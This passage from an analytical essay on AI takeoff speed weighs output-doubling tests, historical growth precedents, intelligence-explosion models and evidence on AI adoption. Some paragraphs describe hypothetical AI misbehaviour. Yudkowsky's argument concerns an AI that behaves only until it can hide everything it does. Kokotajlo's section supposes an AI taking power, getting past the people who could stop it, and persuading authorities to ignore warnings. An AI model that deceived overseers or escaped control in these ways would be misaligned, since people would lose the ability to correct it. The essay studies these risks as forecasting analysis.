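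But they agreed on what Christiano's test meant and disagreed about what would happen. Yudkowsky said that if an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as the first one-year doubling, he would happily predict that no four-year doubling would come before it. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, can reach very different conclusions even when definitions are held constant.

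Much of the debate was about thresholds. Christiano argued that if one system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have reached superintelligence first. Yudkowsky replied that something with 95 percent of the necessary technology may have hardly any of the effect. His examples included chimpanzees, which have brains much like ours but haven't gone 10 percent of the way to the Moon, and nuclear chain reactions. If each neutron leads to 0.999 more on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations, whereas at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold.

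Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers work on usefulness directly and should find most of the gains step by step. This weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, but it doesn't rule out a threshold in AI. The chain reaction shows that a small improvement can have a huge effect, but it doesn't show that AI research has such a threshold or would cross it in days rather than years.

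Yudkowsky also thought that an AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if its abilities grew gradually. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have good reason to behave. It would lose that reason once it could hide everything, and people watching would see little change until it was too late.

The other large disagreement was about regulation. Yudkowsky expected rules and slow institutions to stop AI from raising output much. For example, a company that designs a vaccine in a day may still wait years for permission to sell it. Christiano thought that factories, solar panels, robots and data centres left plenty of room for growth, and that it was unlikely every country would refuse to build them. Someone could share Yudkowsky's fear of a sudden end but expect looser regulation, and so predict that output would double before that end.

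Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet. Christiano proposed betting that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve, and he wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic. He said he would accept 10 percent growth that clearly came from AI as a sign that Christiano's predictions were starting to come true. But Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended before such growth occurred. Ordinary growth in the meantime does little to settle the disagreement because both men expect it, Yudkowsky until the end and Christiano until AI is much more widely used.

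### Working Christiano's test

Suppose people produce 100 units a year, and AI output starts very small and triples every year. In the third column of this table, AI output simply adds to human output. In the last column, AI and people make each other more productive.

| Year | AI output | Total if AI adds to human output | Total if each helps the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | 123 |
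| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 142 |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 178 |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 249 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 746 |
| 6 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,600 |

In the third column, output first doubles within a single year between years 4 and 5. Over the previous four years, it grew from 101.2 to 200, a factor of 1.98. That is just short of a doubling, so the takeoff is fast. Output reaches twice its level of four years earlier about eight days into year 4, just too late for the takeoff to count as slow.

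Ordinary economic growth is enough to change the takeoff from fast to slow. If human output grows by 3 percent a year, total output grows by a factor of 2.19 in the four years before the first one-year doubling. Even 0.4 percent growth a year would be enough to make the takeoff slow. But if AI output quadruples every year instead of tripling, the factor falls to 1.67 even with 3 percent growth in human output, and the takeoff is fast again.

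The real case could well be this close to the line, since Christiano has guessed that AI output was growing two- to fourfold a year. Other measures of the same history are less sensitive to small differences. With human output fixed at 100, AI's share of the total rises from 10 to 90 percent in exactly four years. Another of Davidson's measures, the time annual growth takes to rise from 5 to 20 percent, is about sixteen months.

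The last column calculates output as (√A + √H)², where A and H are what AI and people could each produce alone. Output doubles between years 0 and 3, well before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow. Christiano believes that even modest complementarity of this kind would slow takeoff significantly. One critic replied that this complementarity would be too weak to matter, because slow human steps would hold up fast machines and automating everything would have large advantages.

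Physical bottlenecks could also keep a rise in AI's abilities from showing up in output figures. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical equipment and technology stay the same. Christiano adds that whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow could depend on how much value statisticians give to AI research compared with other work.

### Has output ever taken off this fast?

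AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies a more general version of the test to history. The researchers looked for times when world output doubled in n years without having first doubled in 4n years.

They found one apparent case and one less certain one. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, around the beginning of farming, and had probably never before doubled within 24,000 years. At the growth rate just before that period, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. Output doubled again in the three centuries after 1300, which came close to qualifying, but it had already doubled in the 1,200 years before 1200.

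The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, so even it was slow by this standard. Christiano's slow takeoff could be just as disruptive, with the same sequence happening within a decade or two. Both apparent exceptions also come from the period with the least reliable figures.

Davidson instead divides each doubling time by the next one. He calls a ratio of four or more fast and a ratio of two or less slow. Using Roodman's data, he finds that the doubling time of world output fell from 539 years in the period ending in 1500 to 223, then 83, and then 33 years in the period ending in 1913. Each ratio is between two and three, so the Industrial Revolution is neither fast nor slow on his scale.

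But these older doubling times are calculated from average growth rates between the dates in the data. From 1820 to 1870, for example, output rose by only about half, so it did not actually double in the period that gives the 83-year doubling time. Different dates could give different ratios. For AI, Davidson's best guess was a couple of ratios of three or four, followed by ratios slightly below two, but he put the chance of a ratio above eight at more than 20 percent.

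A fast takeoff by Christiano's test would be very unusual but perhaps not unprecedented. World growth has accelerated so few times that past accelerations are weak evidence about the next one.

### Kokotajlo's case against output

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster listed as the contact for AI Impacts' search, has argued for timing the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, rather than output. He thinks this will probably come before economic growth speeds up, though it could come afterwards.

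Taking power may require less AI than transforming the economy. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could guide a political faction, but using such systems in place of millions of workers would be far too expensive. Taking power may also be quicker, since a conqueror doesn't have to design products, build factories or get past established firms. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. An AI might not need to seize power openly if it could persuade the authorities to keep ignoring people who warn about it.

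Kokotajlo describes two futures in which Christiano's test gives the wrong answer for his purposes:

- **Late deployment.** AI improves for years and everyone can see the danger, but new products take a long time to reach the market. People lose control before output speeds up. Growth then jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without stopping at 30. By Christiano's test this is fast, although people had years of warning.
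- **An expensive breakthrough.** A government takes over the country's large computing centres and helps a company build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon gets past the people who could have stopped it, but it is too expensive to change the economy quickly. Output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one. By Christiano's test this is slow, although people had very little warning.

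The choice of measure affected Kokotajlo's forecasts. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70 percent in the ordinary sense and about 85 percent by Christiano's test.

Kokotajlo also offered a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers controlled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not start growing much faster until the nineteenth century. A critic replied that growth in parts of Europe was already extraordinary by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, and 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent was weaker than he had thought, and that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output. His general argument still stands, but in this case part of the warning missing from world output was visible in the growth of parts of Europe.

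Instead of measuring takeoff speed by output, Kokotajlo would call a takeoff slower the more it has these features before the point of no return: smaller failures to learn from, several different kinds of AI, widespread concern about the risk, many competing projects, and a world already visibly changed by new technology. He admits that this definition is imprecise, but says it captures what people care about. It does capture most of the reasons for wanting a slow takeoff. But if slow takeoff means having plenty of warning, nobody can ask whether a longer takeoff would give more warning.

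Davidson agrees that economic signs may appear only long after AI becomes dangerous. He therefore relies mainly on measures of AI's abilities, though he also reports economic output. But nobody can yet measure the share of all cognitive tasks that AI could automate, while governments already publish output figures. Output is probably the better measure for planning taxes or pensions, and a poor one for deciding when to stop a dangerous experiment.

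### Timing the loss of human influence

Other writers also time the loss of human influence, but they expect it to take many years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reviews two of the main accounts. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over their roles. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, which build up until society collapses.

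In both accounts, the unit of change is society and its institutions, not an AI system or economic output. How fast AI improves doesn't determine how fast society changes. AI could pass human level in a month, and officials might then take thirty years to hand over decisions one by one. In Kasirzadeh's account, the harms accumulate slowly, but the final collapse could be abrupt.

Gradual disempowerment and a point of no return could describe the same events. Over decades, a legislature might follow AI advice a little more each year until it could no longer do without that advice. There might still be a last day on which members could have reversed the process, although Kokotajlo says the point of no return would probably be an extended period rather than a single day.

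Jedlička objects that these accounts leave out organised resistance. In his reading, Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so in them society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People who expect to lose their jobs or their vote may strike, campaign or demand a ban. These reactions could reverse the change or lead different countries down different paths.

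Expectations alone could also cause an abrupt change. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect AI to cross some threshold, whether or not it ever does. His argument gives a reason not to infer a calm political transition from a smooth graph of AI progress. It doesn't show that a gradual loss of influence is unlikely, because he doesn't estimate how likely a social singularity is and uses historical comparisons mainly to illustrate the mechanisms.

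## Would a transformation by AI come as one event or several?

AI could transform programming, medicine, teaching and factory work at very different times, and people in each trade might then remember a separate event. Most forecasts of AI takeoff instead describe a single transformation. Whether the change comes as one event or several depends mainly on how long other sectors take to change once AI can do AI research, and on how much that delay varies between sectors.

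### Why there might be several

AI can pass through three stages in any field. At first, people do the work better than machines. Then each has different strengths, so a person working with AI does better than either alone. Some AI strategists call this middle stage a cyborg period. Finally, AI becomes so good that a human partner adds nothing or gets in the way. Chess and Go have gone through all three stages, while global supply chains have spent decades in the middle one. The two dates to record for each field are therefore when AI starts to make people more effective and when people can no longer improve on AI alone. Some fields may skip the middle stage or never reach the last.

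The order in which fields change matters as well as the number of changes. If AI becomes good at helping governments negotiate and check agreements before it can do AI research, they might agree on limits before AI becomes far more powerful. If AI research comes first, governments would face that more powerful AI with the diplomacy they have now.

Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* compares three possible orders of events. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough suddenly produces extremely capable systems. In a "turbocharged economy", AI first spreads through many industries, making some people very rich and putting many others out of work, and the intelligence explosion comes later. In the third, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions.

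The silent explosion is the closest of these to a single event. Forethought, a research organisation, worries that this scenario gets too much attention, because current systems already seem close to causing large changes and technology rarely makes big jumps. It also warns that real transformations would overlap and build up fairly continuously, so anyone ordering them has to choose thresholds.

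In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give a different reason to expect several changes. They can't rule out that progress will keep accelerating after AI reaches human level, in which case human-level AI might be only one of a series of transformative changes across science and technology. But the acceleration also weakens the case for several events, because if the breakthroughs come faster and faster, people will eventually have no time to recover between them, and the series will feel like one event.

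The report's cost estimates give more support to the case for several events. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold every year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An employer has a reason to hand over a job only when AI costs less than the work is worth. If two jobs need the same amount of computing but one is worth a thousand times as much as the other, the less valuable job becomes worth automating about five years after the more valuable one, even if the same AI could do both from the start.

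### Slow spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that they checked in draft, explains the four steps in their account: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using them, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit them.

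Each step depends on the one before it, but early steps also depend on lessons from later ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after about three hours of training, because it could learn by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades, because their developers had to keep testing them on real roads. Hospitals also have good reason to be cautious. A tool for predicting sepsis from the health-software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

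On this view, fields where mistakes do little harm would change first, and fields where mistakes are dangerous would follow after long trials. Early figures on use fit a slow spread. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but only for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. However, the forecast that the transformation will take decades rests partly on choices that Narayanan and Kapoor think people should make, such as keeping humans in charge of AI systems, and a country that wants to move faster might choose differently.

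The economist Tyler Cowen (2025) is optimistic about AI but expects people to hold it back. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, he argues, much as Yudkowsky does, that AI might come up with good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, but patients would still have to wait for regulators to approve them. He also expects government and subsidised sectors to adopt AI slowly and, like the haircuts in Baumol's example, to take up a growing share of the economy.

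Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which he says would make the world very different after a few decades. But raising growth from 2 to 2.5 percent a year would make output only about 16 percent higher after thirty years than it would otherwise have been, so national statistics would hardly show an event.

Another argument for gradual change is that people do the tasks that AI can't. If an industry depends on 100 tasks and AI can do five of them, people do the other 95. As AI becomes able to do more of the tasks, the work speeds up bit by bit. This is a good reason to expect smooth change within each industry, at least until so few tasks remain that automating them causes a late surge. But it doesn't show whether different industries would change at the same time.

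### Why it might all come at once

Farmers and architects have the same kind of brain, which can learn either job. If a company built an AI that could learn new work as flexibly as people do, thousands of occupations might become automatable within months of one another, without a separate invention for each. Earlier technologies offer little guidance here because machines such as the steam engine could not learn new work.

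Current AI is more uneven than this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Progress may stall on tasks that can't be checked this way. A system could then become superb at programming and mathematics but remain mediocre at management.

AI might also replace workers without anyone having to retrain. An illustrator can take years to master new software, but a magazine that gets usable pictures from an AI can stop commissioning illustrators that day. AI could also do much of the engineering needed to install it, such as connecting it to a firm's databases and rewriting old programs. Forethought adds that new tools can reach people through products they already have, as spam filters did through email. All of this could help AI spread considerably faster, though mainly in work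 that one person can hand over entirely. A hospital can't replace a nurse that quickly if the job also involves lifting patients and calming their families.

The strongest link between sectors may be AI research, since better AI is useful in all of them. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Paleka argues that the leading AI companies are really trying to automate one job, their own research and development. Progress there speeds up further progress, so until those gains begin to shrink, the companies have little reason to automate other jobs except to raise or earn money.

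Paleka therefore expects a fairly steady change for AI researchers, because companies are always trying as hard as they can to automate AI research. Other jobs get less attention at first, and then companies automate them quickly with the help of much better AI, so a teacher or novelist would experience a more abrupt change. He predicts a period of a year or two when publicly available models do much worse at tasks unrelated to AI research than they could if companies put more effort into those tasks.

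This neatly explains how one transformation could be gradual for some people and abrupt for others. But the exception for earning money is big, because AI companies need lawyers, banks and hospitals as customers, so they have a reason to make AI better at their work early. Paleka's argument is also about when AI becomes able to do a job, and he leaves open how much obstacles outside research will slow things down.

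### Three explosions in a row

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how a change in AI research could spread to everything else. In its account, an intelligence explosion causes a technology explosion, which causes an industrial explosion.

In an intelligence explosion, AI increasingly takes over research, including AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every year, while the computing available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent. Better software could also help AI researchers produce still better software, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that this loop would accelerate progress.

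In the technology explosion, all this research produces a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Progress ten times as fast takes far more than ten times as many researchers, because good ideas get harder to find and researchers often duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to roughly double every year for ten years, or grow about a thousandfold. They multiply this by ten because experiments and equipment can't speed up as much as thinking. Even in their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows ten-millionfold in the decade after it matches human research effort.

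That leaves a margin of a thousand, but the calculation assumes that a great deal of thinking can make up for slow experiments. More thinking cannot shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slower areas. This is a fair defence of the claim that a century of progress could happen in a decade. It also means that some fields would change long before others, which supports the view that the transformation would come as several events.

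In the industrial explosion, AI designs and controls robots, robots build factories, and the factories make more robots. Industry could then grow without more human workers. New power stations and high-tech factories currently take one to three years to build. In one of the paper's examples, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years and three quarters of the factories do so, so the number of factories rises by 75 percent every two years and doubles about every two and a half. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about 25 years.

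MacAskill and Moorhouse think that growth could become much faster than this. A $100,000 robot that works around the clock could do the work of five people and pay for itself within six months. They also point out that a fruit fly population can double its total weight in less than a week, so complicated things can copy themselves very quickly, though they admit that flies don't face constraints such as planning permission.

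The three explosions are one event if we count by common cause, since each leads to the next. The industrial explosion would also feed back into the first by producing more chips and electricity for AI. If we count by time gap, the number depends on the delays between them. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a fixed lag of a few years would postpone the technology explosion without cancelling it. Even if they are right, a lag that long could make it a separate event for the people living through it.

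### How fast can the loop go?

In some models, AI capability rises to infinity on a definite date, as world output does in hyperbolic models of economic history. The changes caused by AI would then come in very quick succession just before that date. Ord's paper shows why such a rise is harder to achieve than the usual equation suggests.

That equation has the same form as the one for world output, with AI capability in place of output. A hyperbolic growth curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. In the equation, every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, developers have to finish an improved system before it can help them build another. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time.

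If Aₙ is the capability after n loops, and f(Aₙ) is the improvement made in the next loop, then:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If each loop takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability can't become infinite by any date, but it can still grow faster than any exponential.

Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total over infinitely many loops, and the improvements to add up to an infinite total. The first condition is the harder one to meet, as the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the loops take 2 years, then 1 year, then 6 months, and so on, halving each time, they all fit into four years. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total grows without limit and there is no asymptote.

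Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose every loop doubles capability, the first takes two years, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before, but no loop can take less than a month. Without that limit, capability would become infinite after four years. With it, developers finish six loops in the first four years, which raises capability to 64 times its original level, and eighteen in the first five, which raises it to about 260,000 times. From the sixth loop on, capability doubles every month.

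This suggests a sequence that Ord finds quite plausible, in which progress starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI shortens the loop, settles into a much faster exponential, and finally levels off. This could easily be abrupt within AI research, but the rest of the economy would not change at the same speed, because other loops have different minimum times. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines may take decades.

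### The lag between the laboratory and everyone else

Much of the disagreement is about how long other sectors will take to change after AI research does. Cowen accepts that AI will become very capable and expects it to spread faster than electricity did, but still slowly enough to add only half a percentage point to growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that there may be lags, but expect companies and governments to shorten them because the rewards would be enormous. They argue that if a single country waived its planning rules, it could soon have most of the world's industry.

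The lag matters even more if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that developers have to learn from real use. The generation time then includes the time customers take to adopt a product and discover its faults. A loop may take a few months inside a laboratory but years if it passes through a hospital. If they are right, AI research couldn't get very far ahead of medicine. A silent explosion requires developers to learn nearly everything they need inside the laboratory, which seems more plausible for writing code than for treating patients or running a business.

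### Six months or ten years

To see how much the lag matters, suppose AI becomes able to do all AI research in January 2030 and four other sectors change later, each quickly once it starts. In one version, the slowest sector follows within six months. In another, the sectors change in the same order, but the slowest takes ten years and the other lags are longer in the same proportion. In the last version, every sector waits exactly ten years, perhaps because none of them can use AI until legislators decide who pays for its mistakes.

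| Sector | Lags of up to six months | Lags of up to ten years | The same ten-year lag for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | January 2030 | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| Software | February 2030 | September 2031 | January 2040 |
| Office work | March 2030 | May 2033 | January 2040 |
| Drug development | May 2030 | September 2036 | January 2040 |
| Factories | July 2030 | January 2040 | January 2040 |
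| Events, if gaps of up to two years join changes | 1 | 3 | 2 |

With short lags, the whole transformation is one event lasting six months. With lags of up to ten years, AI research, software and office work form one event, drug development is a second, and factories are a third. Any gap from 20 months to just under 40 gives these three events, so the count doesn't depend on the gap being exactly two years. A longer gap gives one event again, but it lasts ten years.

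The last column shows that a long lag isn't enough to produce many events, because the number of events depends on how much the lags differ. If all the other sectors wait for the same thing, they all change together when it arrives. A longer lag does give more warning, though outsiders might hardly notice the change in AI research in 2030. If they did notice, they would have ten years to prepare for 2040.

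Faster progress can also merge events. In the earlier example of the time-gap rule, six sectors changed in years 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 30, which counted as three events with a two-year threshold. If a century of progress takes a decade, the same six changes happen within three years, and the longest gap between them is 1.9 years. They now count as one event, because technology has sped up but people still need two years to adapt. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare tenfold progress to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

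If progress speeds up in only some sectors, their changes can end up further apart in time. Two sectors might otherwise have changed a year apart, in years 10 and 11. If only the first speeds up tenfold, they change in years 1 and 11. An intelligence explosion could therefore bring some changes closer together and spread others further apart.

### Evidence from AI research

AI has improved abruptly on individual research tasks. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems managed this about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. But reproducing a finished study is only one part of research, and Anthropic points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

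Anthropic's internal figures are more direct. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. This is a very quick change for one kind of work in one company. However, people still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The figure also doesn't mean that research is going 26 percent faster, and Anthropic did not report any sustained doubling of its overall pace.

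One reason is that people still have to check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, from June 2026, reports that human code review had become Anthropic's bottleneck. This looks much like a cyborg period, in which AI does more of the work and people limit the pace.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds up two feedback loops to assess whether AI research could already be accelerating by itself. In the first, better algorithms directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find new algorithms.

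In a made-up example, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of further improvement by 0.3 percent. It also raises AI capability by 0.8 percent, and each 1 percent of capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.5 percent. The effect through AI is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, and adding the direct effect of 0.3 gives a total of 0.7. Because the total is below 1, the growth rate falls unless companies keep adding researchers or computing. If it were above 1, progress would accelerate without these additions.

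Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the total passes 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent a point since coding agents launched. The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. Compounded over those 15 points, a 9 percent gain would make research 3.6 times as productive, compared with eight times for a 15 percent gain.

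The 9 percent comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, so it could be well off, and it seems to be rising. That makes it decent evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by September 2026, but poor evidence about 2027. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that such an acceleration could be narrow, with AI becoming much better at improving AI but not much better at the work most people do.

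### Evidence from everyone else

Firms outside the AI industry are changing more slowly. The share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that pace, it would take about eleven more years to reach 90 percent, although new technologies often spread faster partway through their adoption.

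Like the national share of dial telephones, these figures don't show how long the change takes inside each unit. A firm where one clerk drafts letters with AI may count the same as one that has replaced its whole call centre. The share also doesn't show whether firms that start later will catch up quickly with better AI.

Records of how people use AI give some idea of the stage they have reached. In data from November 2025, Anthropic classed 52 percent of conversations on its Claude website as people working with the AI and 45 percent as people handing tasks over to it. In its previous report, handing tasks over had been slightly more common. Changes to the product may explain part of this reversal, so it doesn't show that automation has stalled, but it is a reason not to assume that every field moves steadily from help to replacement. The ten most common tasks made up 24 percent of use on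 the website and 32 percent among businesses connecting their own software to Claude, which suggests that some jobs are well ahead of others.

AI use also differs between countries. In September 2025, Anthropic found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the size of its working-age population would predict. The figure was 0.27 in India and 0.2 in Nigeria, so use per working-age person was 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Richer countries generally used it more. One company's product is an imperfect guide to AI as a whole, and heavy use doesn't prove that a country's work has changed. Still, if poorer countries follow many years later, a transformation that was a single event in Singapore could be several events for the world.

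The state of robotics is the best reason to expect physical work to change much later than office work. MacAskill and Moorhouse guessed in 2025 that manufacturers were making about 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Robots have been improving quickly, and AI could help design and control them. But production would have to double nearly 17 times to reach a billion a year, which would take until the early 2040s at one doubling a year. Unless AI also greatly shortens the time it takes to build factories, office work could change many years before most manual work does.
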